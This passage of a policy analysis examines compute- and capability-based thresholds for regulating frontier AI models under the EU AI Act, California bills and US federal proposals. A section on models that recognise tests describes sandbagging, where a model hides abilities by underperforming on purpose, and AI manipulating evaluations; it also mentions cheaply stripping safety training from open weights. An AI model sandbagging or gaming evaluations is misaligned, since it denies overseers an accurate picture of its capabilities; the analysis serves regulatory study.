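Under these assumptions, more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year than the year before. The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5×10^25 operations, so only models trained with more than a fifth of that compute could pass 10^25. Once the largest run reaches 10^27, a model trained with a hundredth of that compute will be at the threshold.

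Epoch AI's latest count of models above 10^25 lists 33 and stops in mid-2025, too soon after the forecast to show whether the forecast is on course. Epoch AI had no compute figure for eight of the 33 and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It also found 22 other models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Kumar and Manning took their data from Epoch AI too, so the match between their starting point and its list is not an independent check.

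A month after that forecast, Epoch AI published its own projection for 10^26, using a different method that starts from investment in the largest training run.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, mid-2025 | 33, and possibly up to 22 more | At least 2 |
| Epoch AI's projection, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| April 2025 forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (90% range 103–306) | 81 (90% range 45–148) |
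| Epoch AI's projection, 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

A smooth curve through Epoch AI's two central figures gives about 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's 81 but within their range. Epoch AI's scenarios differ largely because they assume different levels of spending. The most expensive computing cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the lowest scenario and about $1 trillion in the highest.

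The number of models with legal duties could be smaller than these forecasts, because some of the models will never be on sale in Europe and it is unclear whether the AI Act treats video generators as general-purpose. The number could also be larger, because a regulator might count important variants separately. Epoch AI counts a base model and everything its developer later builds on it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once.

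The EU has few people to deal with such a list. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's list. If the unit stayed the same size and the median forecast came true, each person would have more than four models. Many of those models would be old by then, and the unit would manage if it could set them aside quickly, but probably not if it had to read a full risk assessment for each one.

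### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep reducing the training compute needed for a given ability by improving data, model designs and training methods. Suppose that this compute halves every eight months. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take 5×10^25 after eight months, 2.5×10^25 after sixteen, and 10^25 after about 27, because a tenfold cut equals about 3.3 halvings.

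Eight months is an assumption, and the true rate probably differs between abilities, so the table also includes a faster and a slower rate. Its last column starts from October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure.

| Compute needed halves every | Time for a tenfold cut | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
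| 4 months | 13 months | 1.4×10^23 |
| 8 months | 27 months | 3.7×10^24 |
| 12 months | 40 months | 1.1×10^25 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could now reach that ability with little more compute than the European threshold. At the eight-month rate, the model would be below both the European and American thresholds.

The pace may be even faster in late 2026. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a newly trained model under 10^25 can probably beat larger models that are several months old. They are part of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to automate much of AI research soon. Their judgment about current progress can't replace a measured rate.

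Some older evidence suggests that models below the EU threshold can score like models trained with more compute. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, and it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold, but Epoch's method estimated 1.5×10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-v2 took 10^24 operations and scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as many. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen gap could be noise. The DeepSeek gap is harder to dismiss, though high benchmark scores don't always mean equal ability at other work.

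Better methods also help the developers of the largest models, so a small model that catches up with an old one may still be far behind the newest. Whether the law should cover such a model depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so there is now little reason to cover a model that only matches the best of 2023, and the threshold should rise.

The American state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and their measures of harm stay the same from year to year. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen in 2023, an equally capable one can do so in 2026, unless defences have improved in the meantime. A compute threshold meant to prevent catastrophes should therefore fall over time.

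### Distilled models and scientific models

Distillation trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher), and it can give the student an ability much faster than general progress does. Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next. The teacher can also provide the probability it gave to every other word, or its full working for a problem, so the student learns more from each example.

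The student's training total can be very low. Suppose it has 30 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 1.8×10^24 operations. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated a trillion of those tokens, generating them took another 8×10^23. Under the European Commission's rules, the developer must count the compute used to generate the text if the text stays private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. With private text, the total is therefore 2.6×10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold. If training the teacher took as much compute as training xAI's Grok 4, the student's total would be about half a percent of the teacher's.

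At Grok 4's cost per operation, the student model would cost about $2.6 million. New York's original law had a clause for distilled models, but its minimum cost was $5 million, so it would not have covered this model either.

A distilled model (the student) is usually weaker than the model it learns from (the teacher), and the law still covers the teacher. The gap in coverage matters most when the student leaves the developer's control. A company might keep a covered model behind strict safeguards but publish the weights of a distilled version with some of the same dangerous knowledge. An outside company might train a student on answers it bought from the teacher's developer.

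Narrow scientific models are below the general thresholds because they can become good at their subject with far less training. A model that learns only from DNA or protein sequences doesn't also have to learn law, French or programming. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25 and found none. At the time of that search, the lower threshold in AB 1 would therefore have added no such models, even if the bill's definitions allowed for them.

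Lowering the general threshold enough to cover specialized models would also be impractical, because it would bring in too many other models. The 2023 executive order set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the number of models of all kinds above that level at 324 or more, fewer than half of them notable enough for its main database. A separate threshold for each field avoids this problem, but drafters must then specify, for example, how much of a model's data must be biological before the lower threshold applies. They must also identify the dangerous fields in advance.

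### Compute spent after training

A developer or user can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute each time it runs. *Beyond Training* notes that existing compute thresholds don't count this compute, known as inference compute.

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to put into numbers. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

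1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92 percent chance in fifty, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. An attacker who asks for fifty ways to break into a server can run each one and see which works. Someone who asks for fifty ways to make a pathogen would need a laboratory to test them, and most of the wrong ones would take weeks of work. Repeated attempts therefore undermine compute thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

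Developers can also let a model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or connect it to tools, memory and other software so that it works as an agent. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when it answers. The hundredfold gap is an illustration, and the real gap will vary by task. A model trained with 10^24 operations is below every compute threshold for frontier models now in force. Epoch AI thinks that three small reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25.

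Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of several models, or enlarging a trained model instead of starting again. *Beyond Training* takes these methods from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. The European rules deal with much of this because they count the earlier training of any weights that a new model reuses. Inference, however, adds no training to count. Weights that are harmless in one customer's hands can also be dangerous in the hands of another who is willing to pay for a thousand attempts.

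### California's SB 27 as a test

SB 27, a bill introduced alongside AB 1, shows how much can depend on one of these numbers. Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Mowshowitz endorses both bills but considers SB 27 much more aggressive than AB 1.

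The bill is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

The bill would also impose a waiting period. For a certain time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the company could not use the model to automate its own frontier research, though it could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill so far leaves blank both the percentage for the cap and the length of the wait.

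Here, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^25 operations. A very large frontier developer is a company that has trained at least one such model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. They hope it could, "quite optimistically", give the world about a year of extra time. One of their two main objections is that it exempts models under 10^25 FLOP, so companies could use those models for their research.

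This manoeuvre is harder under a disclosure law. Under SB 53, a company that wants to sell a leading model has to accept the duties attached to it. Under SB 27, it could sell the large model and train a second, smaller one for its own researchers. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run just under 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, or one percent of the research spending that puts a company in the bill's top tier.

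The exemption would weaken the waiting period only to the extent that the new small model is better than older models whose wait has ended, since the company can already use those. Suppose the older model is six months old and took 5×10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4. To match it with 10^25 operations, developers would need a fiftyfold gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, that gain would take almost four years. To achieve it in six months, developers would have to halve the compute needed about once a month.

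General progress in training methods is unlikely to be that fast by itself, but the company could also spend more compute on each of the small model's answers, and it might distil the waiting model into the small one. According to Lifland and colleagues' summary, the text bars the company from using a waiting model's output to improve frontier architectures or training processes. That ban may not cover distillation into a model under 10^25 FLOP, which would not be a frontier model. With all three methods combined, Lifland and colleagues' worry about the waiting period is plausible, though they present it only as a probability.

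Their objection to the company test doesn't depend on a forecast. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold. A company that spends $3 billion a year on AI research could move $2.1 billion of it to smaller models. Its counted spending would then be $900 million, so it would no longer be a very large frontier developer, and neither the cap nor the waiting period would restrict how it used even its largest models.

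The state would find such moves hard to check at first. Companies would have to report how they divide their compute, but independent verification of those reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could also choose how to count operations for the cap.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If legislators removed it, a very large developer would have to wait before using any new model for frontier research, including the many small ones its engineers train as experiments. A lower threshold would reduce the problem for a while. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10^24 would cover roughly the same abilities in early 2029 as 10^25 covers today.

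### Changing the number by decision

The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, and it has considered doing so since at least 2025. That year, the law firm Pinsent Masons gave reasons for raising or lowering it. Raising it would reduce the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk, which a Commission spokesperson had described as large. Lowering it would reflect how much DeepSeek had shown developers could do with less compute.

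By August 2025, most of the pressure was to raise the threshold. MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. Epoch AI's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, trained with 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25 operations, and both would fall below the threshold if it rose to 10^26.

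The review then continued without a result. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note from February, lists the review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

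The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October. The Commission had earlier preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. *Beyond Training* still gives 10^25 as the threshold in force in September. The review has not produced a replacement figure.

Raising the threshold once would not keep the list of covered models short for long. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover 81 models at the end of 2028, about half as many as 10^25 would. The Commission would have to raise the figure repeatedly, and each increase would exempt more capable models.

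Delegated acts are quick by legislative standards, but they make planning harder because a developer may start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Raising the threshold does little harm, since the developer has at worst prepared for duties that no longer apply, but lowering it can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules after its developer has made all the important decisions about it. A notice period, such as the 180 days in the FRONTIER Act, would help, but it would also keep the old threshold in force longer.

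California's procedure is slower and more predictable. The Department of Technology must make recommendations to the legislature every year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets no end date. If legislators took up the first report immediately and their bill took effect a year later, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 2.8, again assuming it halves every eight months.

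Changing the thresholds takes a new statute, so companies can at least see a change coming. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits the current figures with giving the law a clear scope, but finds that the definition could be improved. However, companies can also easily plan around a number they know years ahead. Brookings describes critics' worry that a "regulatory cliff" could lead developers to stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold.

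### A threshold that moves with the largest model

Lawmakers could avoid repeated amendments by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Cohere has suggested dynamic thresholds in general terms, and Kumar and Manning tested a specific version that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 newly released models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 35.

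That is a yearly figure, while the 165 models above 10^25 are a running total. Over four years, the relative threshold would cover about 60 models if each stayed covered after its release. That is still far fewer than 165, and the workload would stay fairly level. In Epoch AI's central scenario, 11 notable models are within the same distance of the largest in 2030. Its other scenarios have 3 and 56, so even a relative threshold could cover many models if many companies kept up with the leader.

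The main drawback for developers is that their legal position depends on other developers' training runs. If the largest run took 5×10^26 operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, 5×10^25, and a model trained with 8×10^25 is covered. If a competitor then finishes a run at 2×10^27, the threshold rises to 2×10^26 and the same model falls well below it. The law would have to specify whether the first developer can stop its safety work, even though its model is as dangerous as before.

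The competitor's figure may also be secret, or known only from outside estimates. Overestimating the largest run by a factor of two would double the threshold for everyone. A regulator could collect the compute totals in confidence and publish one threshold each January for the whole year. Developers would then know that year's threshold, but a company planning a run for the following year would still have to guess.

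A relative threshold also makes the problem of small, capable models worse. The compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, and the threshold would rise with it. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, the ratio between the threshold and that compute would grow more than tenfold each year. A relative threshold therefore suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but would be a poor choice for one meant to keep a known dangerous ability from becoming widely available.

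### Counting inference

The remaining repair is to add compute used at inference to the legal total. The difficulty is deciding which compute to add.

Adding up the compute a model uses for all its users would mostly measure its popularity. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens a day for the public. At two operations per active parameter for each token, it uses 2×10^23 operations a day and passes the American threshold of 10^26 in about 500 days, regardless of how capable it is. If a criminal group used the same model to make a thousand attempts to break into a bank, at 100,000 tokens each, the attempts would take 2×10^19 operations in total, a five-millionth of the threshold.

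A limit on compute per task would track the danger more closely. Providers already meter use for billing, so they could flag customers who use unusually large amounts of compute on one problem. But customers could avoid being flagged by splitting a task across many accounts. Providers would also have to read customers' queries to tell which ones belonged to the same task, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

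The paper rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that fifteen rest on technology that major providers already use commercially. One researcher made the ratings, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also assume that the provider cooperates. The paper rates none of the twenty as adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Users who can fine-tune a model can remove restrictions built into it, although controls on the provider's platform may survive.

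If a threshold counted inference compute, developers would lose most of the advance notice that makes training compute attractive to lawmakers. A developer cannot know before release how long customers will let the model reason, how many attempts they will pay for, or what software they will connect it to. If it publishes the weights, it may never find out, because people can run the model on their own computers, where no provider measures its use.

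## Can the law use capability itself as the threshold?

If a law covered every model that could help a novice make a pathogen, it would cover a small distilled model with that ability but not a huge model without it. Lawmakers would not have to revise the threshold whenever developers found a more efficient way to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A capability threshold removes the first proxy. Defining frontier models by the risk they pose would in theory remove both and let a regulator exempt a capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

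### Capability in existing laws and bills

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. When the European Commission does not rely on the compute presumption, it can make that finding on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII gives it seven criteria to consider:

- the number of parameters
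- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the model's reach among businesses in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Only the evaluation results measure ability directly. Most of the other criteria describe what went into the model or how many people use it.

The Act doesn't specify how close to the leader a model must be. Suppose the best model solves 80 percent of the tasks in a test and its rivals solve 77, 70 and 55 percent. The Commission would have to decide which rivals "match" the leader, and another test might rank them differently.

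The 2023 American executive order described dangerous abilities in absolute terms. Its definition included models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards. But the order used a temporary compute threshold, rather than this description, to determine who had to report to the government.

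California uses capability mainly to determine what developers must do once the law covers them. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large frontier developers to choose and publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A July 2025 draft, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), would also have made developers disclose when a model exceeded a threshold. By September, legislators had merged the draft's separate term "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

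AB 1 brings back the term "dangerous capability", which Mowshowitz discusses as one of the bill's definitions, separate from its definition of a frontier model. Mowshowitz also notes that the bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The bill would still use compute to determine which models are frontier models, so a model trained with 9×10^24 operations would fall below its threshold even if it had a dangerous capability.

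### How companies define a biological threat

AI companies have written much more detailed capability thresholds than legislators have. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two. OpenAI calls a capability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold, which it calls a "critical capability level", for this kind of weapon.

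| Threshold | Who would get the help | What they could do with it | Baseline for comparison | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated | Applies its "ASL-3" protections, including filters, access controls and security against theft |
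| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Extends those protections to more uses and shares likely threats with policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Requires adequate safeguards before deployment |
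| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the laboratory equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known or new one without human help | None stated | Requires adequate safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Reference scenarios | Strengthens security and deployment controls |

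Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar, since both concern people with some technical training and weapons that already exist. Their upper thresholds differ more. A model might let an experienced virologist develop a dangerous new virus but be unable to take the virologist's place on a team of recent graduates. That model would appear to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns help to an expert, but would probably not meet Anthropic's, which requires the model to substitute for one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world who could do the work.

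The consequences of crossing the upper threshold also differ by company. OpenAI requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those at its lower threshold, but covering more uses. It thinks the whole industry should go further and protect such models from well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it does not commit to doing this alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, distinguishes these recommendations from the protections Anthropic promises whatever its competitors do.

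Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline. Testers who compare a new model with the tools of 2021 measure everything AI has added since then. If they compared it with last month's models, each new model might add too little to cross the threshold, even as the total danger grew.

None of these thresholds specifies how much help is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them. A company can decide this internally, but a court deciding whether a developer broke the law would need the law's text to specify it.

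Anthropic can also rewrite its thresholds quickly. It issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, and the company said the new wording fits the threat better. Frequent revision is useful in a field that changes this fast, but a law that copied the February wording would no longer have matched Anthropic's policy by the end of May.

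### Testing to find out whether to test

A developer knows before training whether a compute threshold will require it to test a model, but with a capability threshold it has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing. A developer that never tests for a dangerous ability has no evidence that the law applies, and a regulator without test results can hardly prove that it does.

An early draft of SB 1047, California's 2024 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let developers exempt a model before training began if they determined that it would not have a "hazardous capability". The draft first required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. Legislators changed this to "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. Under either standard, a developer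 seeking the exemption would have had to predict the abilities of a model it had not yet trained. The bill that reached the governor defined covered models by compute and cost instead.

To get advance warning from its tests, Anthropic included a sixfold safety margin in an early version of its policy. The margin was meant to leave room for a model to grow between rounds of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It relied instead on past observations and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

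To find out which models meet a capability threshold, lawmakers could make every developer run a basic test, but this would burden thousands of small companies. They could also use another measure to decide who must test, as AB 1 does with compute.

### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on how testers use the model. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20 percent chance of completing each task on each attempt. If testers allow three attempts per task, the model will complete about 49 percent of the tasks and fall below the threshold. If they allow four, it will complete about 59 percent and the law will cover it.

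The law would therefore have to specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, and how much time and computing it is allowed. Those rules would soon be out of date, because developers and users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Developers would also have a reason not to try too hard to draw out those abilities in the test, since a low score would spare them legal duties.

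Even a company that wants accurate results can test its models inadequately. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. The company thought it probably hadn't underestimated its models by much, and it began to track such gaps.

The tests must also account for changes other people might make to the model. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may score zero on a biology test because of its safety training, even if it could answer the questions without that training. Outsiders can cheaply remove the training from a model with downloadable weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. The definition in the 2023 executive order included models that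 someone could easily modify. Under a definition like that, testers would have to remove the safety training themselves and test the result.

### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may work out from a task's wording or setting that it is being tested, and behave differently than in ordinary use. It might deliberately underperform to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and advanced tests for sandbagging. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to show its systems are safe from sabotage, partly because AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

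Capability tests can show that a model is above a threshold more convincingly than they can show that it is below one. If a model designs a working cyberattack in a test, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have missed a technique that would have let it succeed, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging.

This makes the burden of proof important. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous, developers could escape coverage by testing poorly. If developers instead had to prove that their models were not dangerous, less conclusive tests would bring more models under the law, including some harmless ones.

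The companies have already faced this choice under their own policies. In a 2026 announcement about cybersecurity, OpenAI reported, based on test results and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" that a model had reached its Critical threshold. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks as an additional precaution.

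Anthropic replaced that policy two weeks later, and the current one uses numbers for this threshold. Models can cross it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by doubling the pace of AI progress. If progress without much help from AI is a ninefold gain a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Even with these figures, somebody must estimate what the pace would have been without AI and judge whether AI caused the difference.

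### Benchmarks that wear out

A statute could avoid some of this judgement by naming a public benchmark and a passing score. But benchmarks become less informative as models improve and as the questions leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which models fix real software bugs. According to a September Epoch AI page on the benchmark, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

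These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Remembered answers raise a model's score even if it lacks the ability being tested, and correct but unexpected solutions lower its score because the test marks them wrong. If a law had set its threshold at a fixed score on SWE-bench Verified, legislators would have needed a different test, because moving the threshold up or down would not have fixed the problem.

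Keeping the questions secret slows this decay, but then developers cannot run the test themselves to learn whether their models meet the threshold. A regulator could let them submit models for scoring if it had enough staff and computing power to score them promptly.

### From test scores to the laboratory

Even a well-run test may not predict harm. A model can answer difficult questions about viruses but be of little use to a novice who has to grow cells, avoid contamination and work out why an experiment failed.

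Hong and colleagues examined this gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, some of whom had help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of biology tasks.

This trial is better evidence about practical help than any written test, because the novices had to do the physical work and random assignment made the groups comparable. Its results suggest that a law with a threshold based on written biology questions could have covered models that gave novices little practical advantage at the time.

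The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the two groups were equal in size and 10 percent of the novices without AI succeeded. If AI doubled that to 20 percent, a trial with 153 people would probably still show no statistically significant difference. Doubling the success rate would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon.

The models were also from mid-2025 and more than half a year old when the results appeared, so the results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. A regulator that waited for such a trial before applying the law would usually be studying models that developers had since replaced.

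Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That decision is compatible with the trial's result, since a company can reasonably take precautions before anyone has shown that a model helps novices. A legislature, however, might hesitate to impose fines based on the same evidence.

### Who decided about Claude Mythos 5.2

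In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower biology threshold. In November, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

The higher threshold cannot be tested directly, because researchers would have to give a well-funded team the model, ask the team to develop a weapon as deadly as a pandemic, and compare its progress with that of a team without the model. Anthropic must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as how the model does on safer parts of the work and how experts judge its answers. The company acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

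Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the evidence and made the decision. Mowshowitz, writing about the release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the result but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. That doubt is more serious for a legal threshold than a disagreement about this one model, because a test that detects a dangerous model only after its abilities have jumped can still delay a release but leaves no time to secure the model beforehand.

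SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish its thresholds and how it assesses them, but it does not assign any official to decide whether Mythos 5.2 crossed them. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers need to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* compares ways of sorting AI systems into tiers of access, which is a similar decision. Developers can sort them quickly, but nobody verifies their choices. Thresholds set by law have more authority but are slow and coarse. The paper favors an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute.

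### A federal definition that changes

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal centre that tests AI models, to develop a "dynamic" definition of a frontier model in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on the capabilities relevant to the harms that frontier laws are meant to prevent, and would update it regularly. Maldonado expects this to keep the category small and to stop legal definitions from diverging further.

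An agency can build expertise that few legislators have, and it can change a rule without a new statute. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, also calls for a federal agency with the power to set standards. It argues that without one, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

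American export controls on supercomputers support the case for updating thresholds, but also show how hard it is. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". The same thing could happen if Congress let CAISI change only the passing score on a named test and the test became obsolete. CAISI would also need the power to replace the test.

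#### Speed and legal certainty

Federal agencies can also be slow to make rules. They must usually publish a proposed rule, collect public comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of major regulations typically adds several more months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress could also set shorter deadlines in the statute.

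If CAISI did move quickly, developers would face the same uncertainty as under the EU's delegated acts, because the definition could change during a training run. Congress could apply the old definition to any model already in training, but this would exempt the models that prompted the change.

Publishing the tests would help developers predict whether the law would cover their models, but it would also make it easier to train models to pass or fail. The classified cyber benchmark under the 2026 executive order avoids that problem, and its secrecy is easier to defend because the order is voluntary. A company facing fines under a secret test would have strong grounds to complain.

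CAISI could also define a model as frontier until regulators understand its abilities. *Legal Considerations* compares this approach to the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the government keeps a list of known chemicals and treats any other as new. The definition would cover models that might have unforeseen abilities, but it would exclude a model that regulators already knew could help make a pathogen, so a separate rule would have to cover that risk. Officials would also need a way to decide when they understood a model well enough.

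#### How much Congress can delegate

American courts have become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in statutes. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a doctrine that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Under that doctrine, a court upheld a 2010 Department of Energy rule that defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers had argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court could decide for itself which definition better fits the statute.

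The same could happen to CAISI if Congress used the term "frontier model" without saying that the agency could define it. Congress can avoid this by explicitly giving CAISI the power to write and update the definition. *Loper Bright* does not prevent an agency from using such authority.

Deciding how broad the power should be is harder. If Congress authorised only a compute figure, CAISI might be unable to respond to a breakthrough that made compute irrelevant. If it authorised CAISI to cover any model it considered dangerous, unelected officials would decide which companies the law regulates. Under current doctrine, Congress need only give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. But Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies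 only the details. If the Court adopted that view, it might strike down a broad delegation.

A safer statute would name the harms, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, specify how much help from a model is too much, and let CAISI choose and replace the tests. Congress would then have to decide whether a model meets the threshold when it enables one novice in ten thousand to cause such harm or only when it enables most novices, which the companies' thresholds leave open. The draft Great American AI Act avoids that decision by using the states' compute figure.

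## Should the threshold apply to the company instead of the model?

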